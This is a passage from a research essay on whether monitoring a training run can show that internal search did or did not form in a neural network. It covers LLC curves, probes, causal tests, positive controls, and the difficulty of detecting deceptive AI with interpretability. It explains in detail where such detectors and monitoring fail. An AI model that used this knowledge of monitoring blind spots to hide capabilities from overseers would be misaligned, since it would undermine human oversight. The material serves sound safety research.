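This is a good reason to look at LLC curves, but it does not guarantee that researchers will find anything. The weighted look-ahead example shows that shallow and deep search need not be separate solutions. Separate solutions can also have the same LLC, as the hexagon and the pentagon variant do in the toy model of superposition. Ji and colleagues found that a known circuit for matching brackets grew largely in ways that barely changed their LLC-like count.

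Other internal measures might change when the loss does not. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) studies recurrent networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and tracks the rank of their hidden features, roughly the number of independent directions the features use. The rank grew late in training, long after the loss was low, in networks whose solutions would later extrapolate, but stayed flat in a variant that found a shortcut early. The paper compares only five checkpoints, too few to distinguish a jump from gradual growth, and a rise in rank does not by itself indicate search.

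### Does gradient descent select for search?

Both arguments assume that training leads to search. The usual reason for expecting this is that a search procedure can be more compact than the behaviour it produces. The post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that gradient descent does not favour short programs. Human programmers do, because their time usually costs more than the computer's, and the shortest program for a problem is often some form of search. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass, so any it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. The number of candidates can also grow quickly. With three choices at each junction, there are 81 routes after four junctions and 243 after five.

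The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where heuristics help little. Sokoban levels and the specially built graphs are arguably such tasks, so finding search there does not establish what happens in language models.

Part of the dispute is about the word "search". One commenter used it to mean any general method that takes an objective and returns a good plan. In this commenter's view, people solve hard problems mostly by finding subproblems and analogies. Enumerating actions is an inefficient special case of search. The post's author would call such reasoning "not very search-like" because it evaluates so few candidates. Another commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics together with an efficient search that uses them. The author agreed that search is a matter of degree.

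The argument from computing requirements is good when every route needs its own evaluation, but weaker when routes can share work. In the graph networks, each merging step reused results from earlier layers, so the networks did not list every path separately. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes a transformer with k layers that can check whether the goal lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 129 steps for ten layers. Chess positions are harder to combine in this way, so the amount of computation search needs remains a serious obstacle in chess.

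Training therefore probably favours search where heuristics fail and candidates can share computation. In most other tasks, a large set of heuristics with a little search mixed in seems more likely, and that mixture is the outcome least likely to appear in a single jump.

### Learning through many small changes

Search might also form through a huge number of tiny transitions spread across many parameters. A critic of the LLC results expects the behaviours that matter most for safety to form this way. These transitions could add up to a smooth curve, like the ten skills in the earlier example. If an ability to search consisted of 1,000 equal improvements at random times, any 1% of the run would contain about ten of them, give or take three, so no part of the run would stand out.

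A mechanism spread across much of a network can still form quickly. Most channels in the Sokoban network store planned routes, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that its winner-takes-all connections had the right signs very early in training. We don't know which pattern is typical of large models, because nobody has tracked search as it formed in one.

Researchers in developmental interpretability accept that not every dangerous capability has to form through a transition, but they start with those that do because they are harder to anticipate. They also point out that part of a network may strengthen steadily even though its effect on the overall computation does not grow steadily.

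However, gradual changes are easier to anticipate only if researchers measure the right quantity, and researchers who focus on transitions could miss a search ability that develops slowly.

### Detecting a transition and recognizing it

Even if search always formed through a transition, researchers might not detect it. Suppose search helps in only 1% of mazes and raises the share solved in those mazes from 40% to 90%. In a random sample of 1,000 mazes, the overall score would rise by half a percentage point. If the network solves about 80% of mazes, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, so the change would be too small to detect. It would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,000 mazes where search helps, but researchers would need to know in advance which mazes those are.

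Researchers can also detect a transition without recognizing what it means. The final drop in the graph-search transformers' loss was easy to see, but a better heuristic could have caused a similar drop. To identify the algorithm, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time, kept those that affected the answer and worked out which parts of the input each one depended on. They did this for 2,000 inputs and found the merging procedure in the trained networks but not in the untrained one. The method needs so many passes through the network that they used it only on small models.

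Lubana and colleagues suggest an easier way to start. If several tasks improve suddenly at the same time, researchers can ask what the tasks have in common, build a test for it, and use the test to estimate when a new run will improve. If mazes, scheduling puzzles and short proofs all improved together, for example, shared planning machinery would be a plausible explanation, but a better memory for long inputs could also produce the pattern. Researchers would still have to examine the mechanism.

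## Can an uneventful training run show that no search formed?

An uneventful training run can be evidence against search in a network, but nobody has yet used one to rule search out. An uneventful run is either quiet or understood. In a quiet run, researchers monitored for sudden changes and detected none. In an understood run, the network changed, but researchers explained every change with a known mechanism.

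Either kind of evidence has to cover the whole network to show that no search formed. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, an essay on AI safety research, separates questions about one part of a model, such as what a particular attention head does, from questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains an optimizer anywhere. It calls the ability to answer the first type of question best-case transparency and the ability to answer the second worst-case transparency. According to the essay, most existing tools provide only the first.

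### The argument from a quiet run

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If search had formed, it would have formed through a sharp transition.
2. The detectors would have caught that transition.
3. No detector fired.
4. Therefore, search probably did not form.

An example with invented numbers shows how much each premise matters. Suppose we put the chance that search formed at 10% before looking at the training record. The detector catches 90% of sharp transitions to search, but it also fires in 20% of all other runs, including those where search forms gradually.

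Suppose search forms in 100 of 1,000 such runs, sharply in 70 and gradually in 30. Seven of the sharp cases are quiet because the detector misses them, and 24 of the gradual cases are quiet. Of the 900 runs without search, 720 are quiet. That makes 751 quiet runs, of which 31 contain search, so a quiet run lowers the probability of search from 10% to about 4%.

| Share of search that forms sharply | Quiet runs with search | Quiet runs without search | Probability of search after a quiet run |
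|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| 70% | 31 | 720 | 4.1% |
| 20% | 66 | 720 | 8.4% |
| 0% | 80 | 720 | 10% |

The weakest premise is that search forms sharply. We have no good estimate of how often this happens, and search can deepen gradually. A better detector would not solve this problem. In the 70% case, a detector that caught every sharp transition would only lower the probability that an uneventful run contains search from 4.1% to 3.2%, because search formed gradually in most of the runs where it was missed.

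Nobody has measured how often any of these tools detects search, so the assumption about the detector is also untested. If the detector found only half of the sharp transitions, the result in the 70% case would be 7.6%.

The result also depends on the starting probability. In the 70% case, an uneventful run multiplies the odds of search by about 0.39, so a starting probability of 50% would fall only to 28%. Bengio and colleagues argue for a low starting probability for dangerous predictors, partly because their training would not reward danger. That reason doesn't apply to search, because search can make a predictor more accurate and training rewards accuracy.

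Uneventful runs may also be rare. Hoogland and colleagues found internal changes in four of the five training stages of a language model with only 3 million parameters. A detector sensitive enough to catch search might flag changes in almost every run of a larger model, and researchers would have to explain each one.

### The argument from an understood run

Explaining the changes leads to a different argument.

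1. Researchers found every important change in the network.
2. A known mechanism explains each change.
3. Whatever the explanations leave out does not contain search.
4. None of the known mechanisms is itself a form of search.
5. Therefore, search did not form.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives a good idea of what an understood run might look like. Parley trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols on the level below, and the symbols on the lowest level are the tokens of the sentence, so a sentence has between 8 and 27 tokens. The network has to predict the last token from the others and is never given the hidden symbols above the tokens.

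The main difficulty is working out which tokens belong together. If a sentence ends in a, b and c, the three tokens may form a triple, or b and c may form a pair while a belongs to the previous group. The inside-outside algorithm, a standard method in computational linguistics, resolves this in two passes. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens and computes the probability that each hidden symbol would produce each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to correct these results, for example by ruling out a pair that looks correct locally but cannot be part of any complete sentence. The algorithm gives the best possible prediction for this task.

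Parley measured the loss on sentences made only of triples. These were the hardest to learn and made up only about one in 8,000 training sentences. The loss fell in stages, and Parley could calculate where the plateaus should be. While the network cannot distinguish pairs from triples, its loss should be about

ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2,

where v is the number of different tokens and f is the share of all possible pairs or triples that the grammar allows. In the experiment, v was 8 and f was 1/4, which gives 1.21 nats. Once the network recognizes that the sentence ends in a triple, the second term disappears and the loss should be about 0.69, the same as for a guess between two equally likely tokens.

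Parley then took one checkpoint from each stage and trained linear probes to read the hidden symbols from its activations.

| Stage | Training step of the checkpoint | What the network can use | Hidden symbol that becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | The last few tokens, without knowing how they are grouped | None required |
| 1b | 16,384 | The last few tokens, knowing that they form a triple | The one above tokens 22–24 |
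| 2 | 262,144 | The two lowest levels of rules | The one above tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | All three levels of rules | The one above tokens 1–9 |

In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the probes could read the hidden symbols by the middle layer, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction. One would expect this order if the first half of the network performs the inside pass and the second half the outside pass.

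The study explains the loss unusually well because the final plateau is the lowest loss any method could achieve, which leaves no further improvement for an unknown mechanism to explain. However, a network could reach that plateau in more than one way.

### An explained loss can still hide search

The inside-outside algorithm considers many parses, which are ways of grouping the tokens, but it adds up their probabilities instead of selecting one, so it falls just short of search as defined here. Parley notes that changing the operation in the inside pass turns the algorithm into other standard parsers. For example, if it took the largest probability instead of the sum, it could select the most probable parse. That would be search, like the parser's choice between two readings of "I saw the man with the telescope".

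In this grammar, the two versions would make almost exactly the same predictions, because a complete sentence nearly always has only one possible parse, so the sum over parses equals the maximum. The loss plateaus would be the same, and the probes could find the same hidden symbols. The study therefore cannot show whether the network searches. Telling the two versions apart would require sentences with several valid parses, or interventions on the part of the network that combines the probabilities.

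Another of Parley's experiments shows that the loss value does not identify the algorithm. Networks trained only on triples never have to work out the grouping, so they can use a simpler method, but their later plateaus are almost the same as those of networks that do. The difference appeared only when Parley probed the layers. In a three-layer network trained on triples, the best prediction for each stage was already readable after the layer with the same number.

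The probes also have a limit, which *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states as a theorem. Two sets of activations must differ if a probe gives different results for them, but they may also differ when it gives the same result. A probe can therefore prove that a network makes some distinction, but it can prove the absence of one only if it preserves all the information in the activations. A probe that identifies a hidden symbol discards the information about how the network arrived at it.

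### How much of the network must researchers understand?

In a large network, the weakest premise is that the unexplained part contains no search. The essay *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out a hidden circuit. No percentage is enough by itself, because it also matters what the unexplained part does, and a mechanism that affects only a few predictions barely changes the average loss.

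One commenter on the essay suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand. This is a good idea, because if that part works well enough alone, the contents of the rest no longer matter. Another commenter replied that they knew of no explanation that accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the small part of a model it addresses. Another objection was that a reconstruction that seems understood can carry information nobody has interpreted, for example in the exact strengths of its features.

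In Parley's experiment, researchers could replace the network with the inside-outside algorithm without hurting performance on the task. Nobody can do this for a language model. Parley's calculations required the complete grammar, which determines the best possible loss and the hidden symbols to look for. We have none of these for natural language, and Parley acknowledges that inside-outside computation does not account for all of language processing.

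The clear stages might also disappear under ordinary language-model training. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small transformers to predict every token in sentences from recursive grammars, in which a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind. The networks learned the parts of the grammar in parallel. The paper contrasts this with earlier results on non-recursive grammars, where networks trained to predict only the last token learned in stages.

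Schulz and colleagues account for the loss in another way, without relying on stages. They prove that the gap between a model's loss and the best possible loss is exactly the sum of contributions from the parts of the grammar. A gap of 0.4 nats might, for example, consist of 0.3 from one type of phrase and 0.1 from another. This shows where in the grammar the remaining errors lie, but not how the model makes its correct predictions.

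Explanations can also go out of date during a run. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which an algorithm persists but the components implementing it change, and others in which induction heads change function. Researchers who explained a mechanism at one checkpoint would therefore have to recheck the explanation later.

### Positive controls

As a positive control, researchers could train the same architecture on a task where search is known to form, then apply the same detectors with the same settings. A recurrent network could be trained on Sokoban, and a small transformer on finding paths in graphs where shortcut heuristics fail.

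The control needs the same architecture because small differences can change what forms during training. Parley's three-layer transformers never reached the final plateau on sentences with mixed pairs and triples, even when they were wider and trained for about 10 million steps, whereas six-layer transformers did. A failed three-layer control would have been weak evidence about the six-layer network.

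A few successes are not enough to establish a high detection rate. If a detector detects search in five control runs out of five, its true rate could still be as low as 55%, since a detector with that rate would get five out of five about one time in twenty. Showing a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successes out of 29. Some controls should develop search gradually. Others, used to measure the detector's false alarm rate, should develop a better heuristic but no search.

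Researchers also need to be certain what each control contains. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this is hard for beliefs and goals, because several descriptions may predict a system's behaviour equally well and there may be no fact about which is right. Search is easier to verify, since researchers can confirm it by finding competing candidates and changing which one the network selects. But a team that builds both the detector and the controls may overlook the same forms of search in both, so having a separate team build the controls would reduce this risk.

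### Checkpoints, seeds and thresholds

The record should include dense checkpoints from early in training, because the Sokoban network's selection mechanism had the right signs within the first 1% of the run. An exactly reproducible run would be better still, since researchers could recompute any missing stretch. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model intended to be the first with a fully verifiable release, including its weights, data, training recipe and pretraining computation. Its training uses reproducible operations, so anyone could check that the published record matches the run that produced the model, which saved checkpoints alone cannot prove.

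Training with several random seeds helps distinguish what a setup usually produces from an accident of one run. Barez and colleagues report that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, but that some runs differ substantially. Even if search formed in 20% of runs, there would be a 33% chance of seeing none in five runs. Runs with other seeds also provide only indirect evidence about the model people will use.

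Researchers should fix their thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise, they can make an eventful run look uneventful by deciding afterwards that a bump was too small to count. In the gridworld experiments, for example, no phase met the cutoff when it was too strict. Barez and colleagues recommend setting an acceptable range for each measurement in advance and deciding then what to do if the network leaves that range. They know of no published system that carries out the full procedure at scale.

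### Causal tests at each change

Parley's probes show what information the network contains, but not whether the network uses it. Likewise, *Where's the Plan?* found that, at the line break between two lines of verse, most of the language models it tested contained information suited to planning a rhyme. But all the Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and all the Llama 3 models up to 70 billion relied on the last word of the first line to produce the rhyme. Probe results alone would have suggested that these models planned at the line break.

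In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) ran causal tests throughout training. Their transformer of about 2 million parameters learned a game in which potions turn one stone into another. Each round uses 8 of 108 possible stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and each pair of opposite potions moves a stone back and forth along one axis of the cube. The researchers withheld all examples of one pair, which left two disconnected groups of four stones. The network had to infer what the missing potions did.

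The researchers split the network's accuracy into three factors:

P(one of the 8 stones) × P(correct half, given one of the 8) × P(correct stone, given the correct half).

The network first learned to choose from the 8 stones. It then became accurate within the correct half, before it could reliably tell which half was correct. Saha and colleagues attributed this odd order to a shortcut. The stones' reward values help reveal which stones are neighbours. Each stone has three neighbours, only one in the correct half, so a network that guesses among them will usually choose the wrong half.

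To test this explanation, they hid the reward values at every epoch's checkpoint. Hiding all of them reduced accuracy to below 10%, but in some tests the network solved the task in another way when part of its usual information was missing. An explanation of how a network normally solves a task can therefore miss a second method that it uses only when the first is blocked. A network that normally relies on heuristics might likewise have search as a backup.

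### Search that was already there

A detector that looks for changes will miss search that was present from the start. A randomly initialized network is very unlikely to contain a working search procedure, but fine-tuning starts from a trained network, which might. An uneventful fine-tuning run could then still end with a model that searches. Researchers therefore need to test the first checkpoint directly for search, as well as look for later changes.

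### Search that the test data do not activate

A network may also search only on some inputs. Earlier researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme when given the first line of a rhyming couplet. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same task, and it found a suitable rhyme without planning. Gemma did plan on some programming tasks, however, so anyone who had tested it only on the couplet might have wrongly concluded that it never plans.

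Larger samples help, but they can still miss rare cases. If a network searches on one input in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including no input that triggers search. Local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates have a similar limitation, because they depend on the data used to measure the loss.

One response is to look for a precursor, something that has to be present before search can occur, such as an ability to represent several candidates at once. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* discusses precursor checking as a way to rule out deception. A precursor might be active on many more inputs than search itself. But the method works only if search cannot form without the chosen precursor, and nobody has established this for any precursor of search.

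### Search that forms in later training

A record of pretraining does not cover post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether post-training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has or creates new ones.

There is a fair amount of evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing machinery. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit or added only a thin layer of new behaviour on top of existing abilities. In another listed study, fine-tuning bypassed an ability but left it in place. In such cases, carefully examining the pretrained model would reveal much of the relevant machinery.

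Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then used reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded only correct final answers. The transformer learned to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a language model, on a task that involves simplifying logic circuits. After RL, it could find short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 attempts before RL.

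The new strategies also depended on pretraining, emerging only when it had organized the simple steps into procedures that RL could later compress. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model provides weak components, which RL combines into reliable strategies. RL could plausibly form search in the same way, by connecting a generator and an evaluator that pretraining had left unconnected. Even a full understanding of the pretraining run would therefore not rule out search forming later.

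Researchers would also need separate thresholds for RL. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the most prominent features at successive checkpoints and found that their ranking changed much more under RL than under supervised fine-tuning. A detector tuned on supervised runs might therefore flag changes constantly during RL. Monitoring has to continue until the last update before deployment and resume whenever someone trains the model further.
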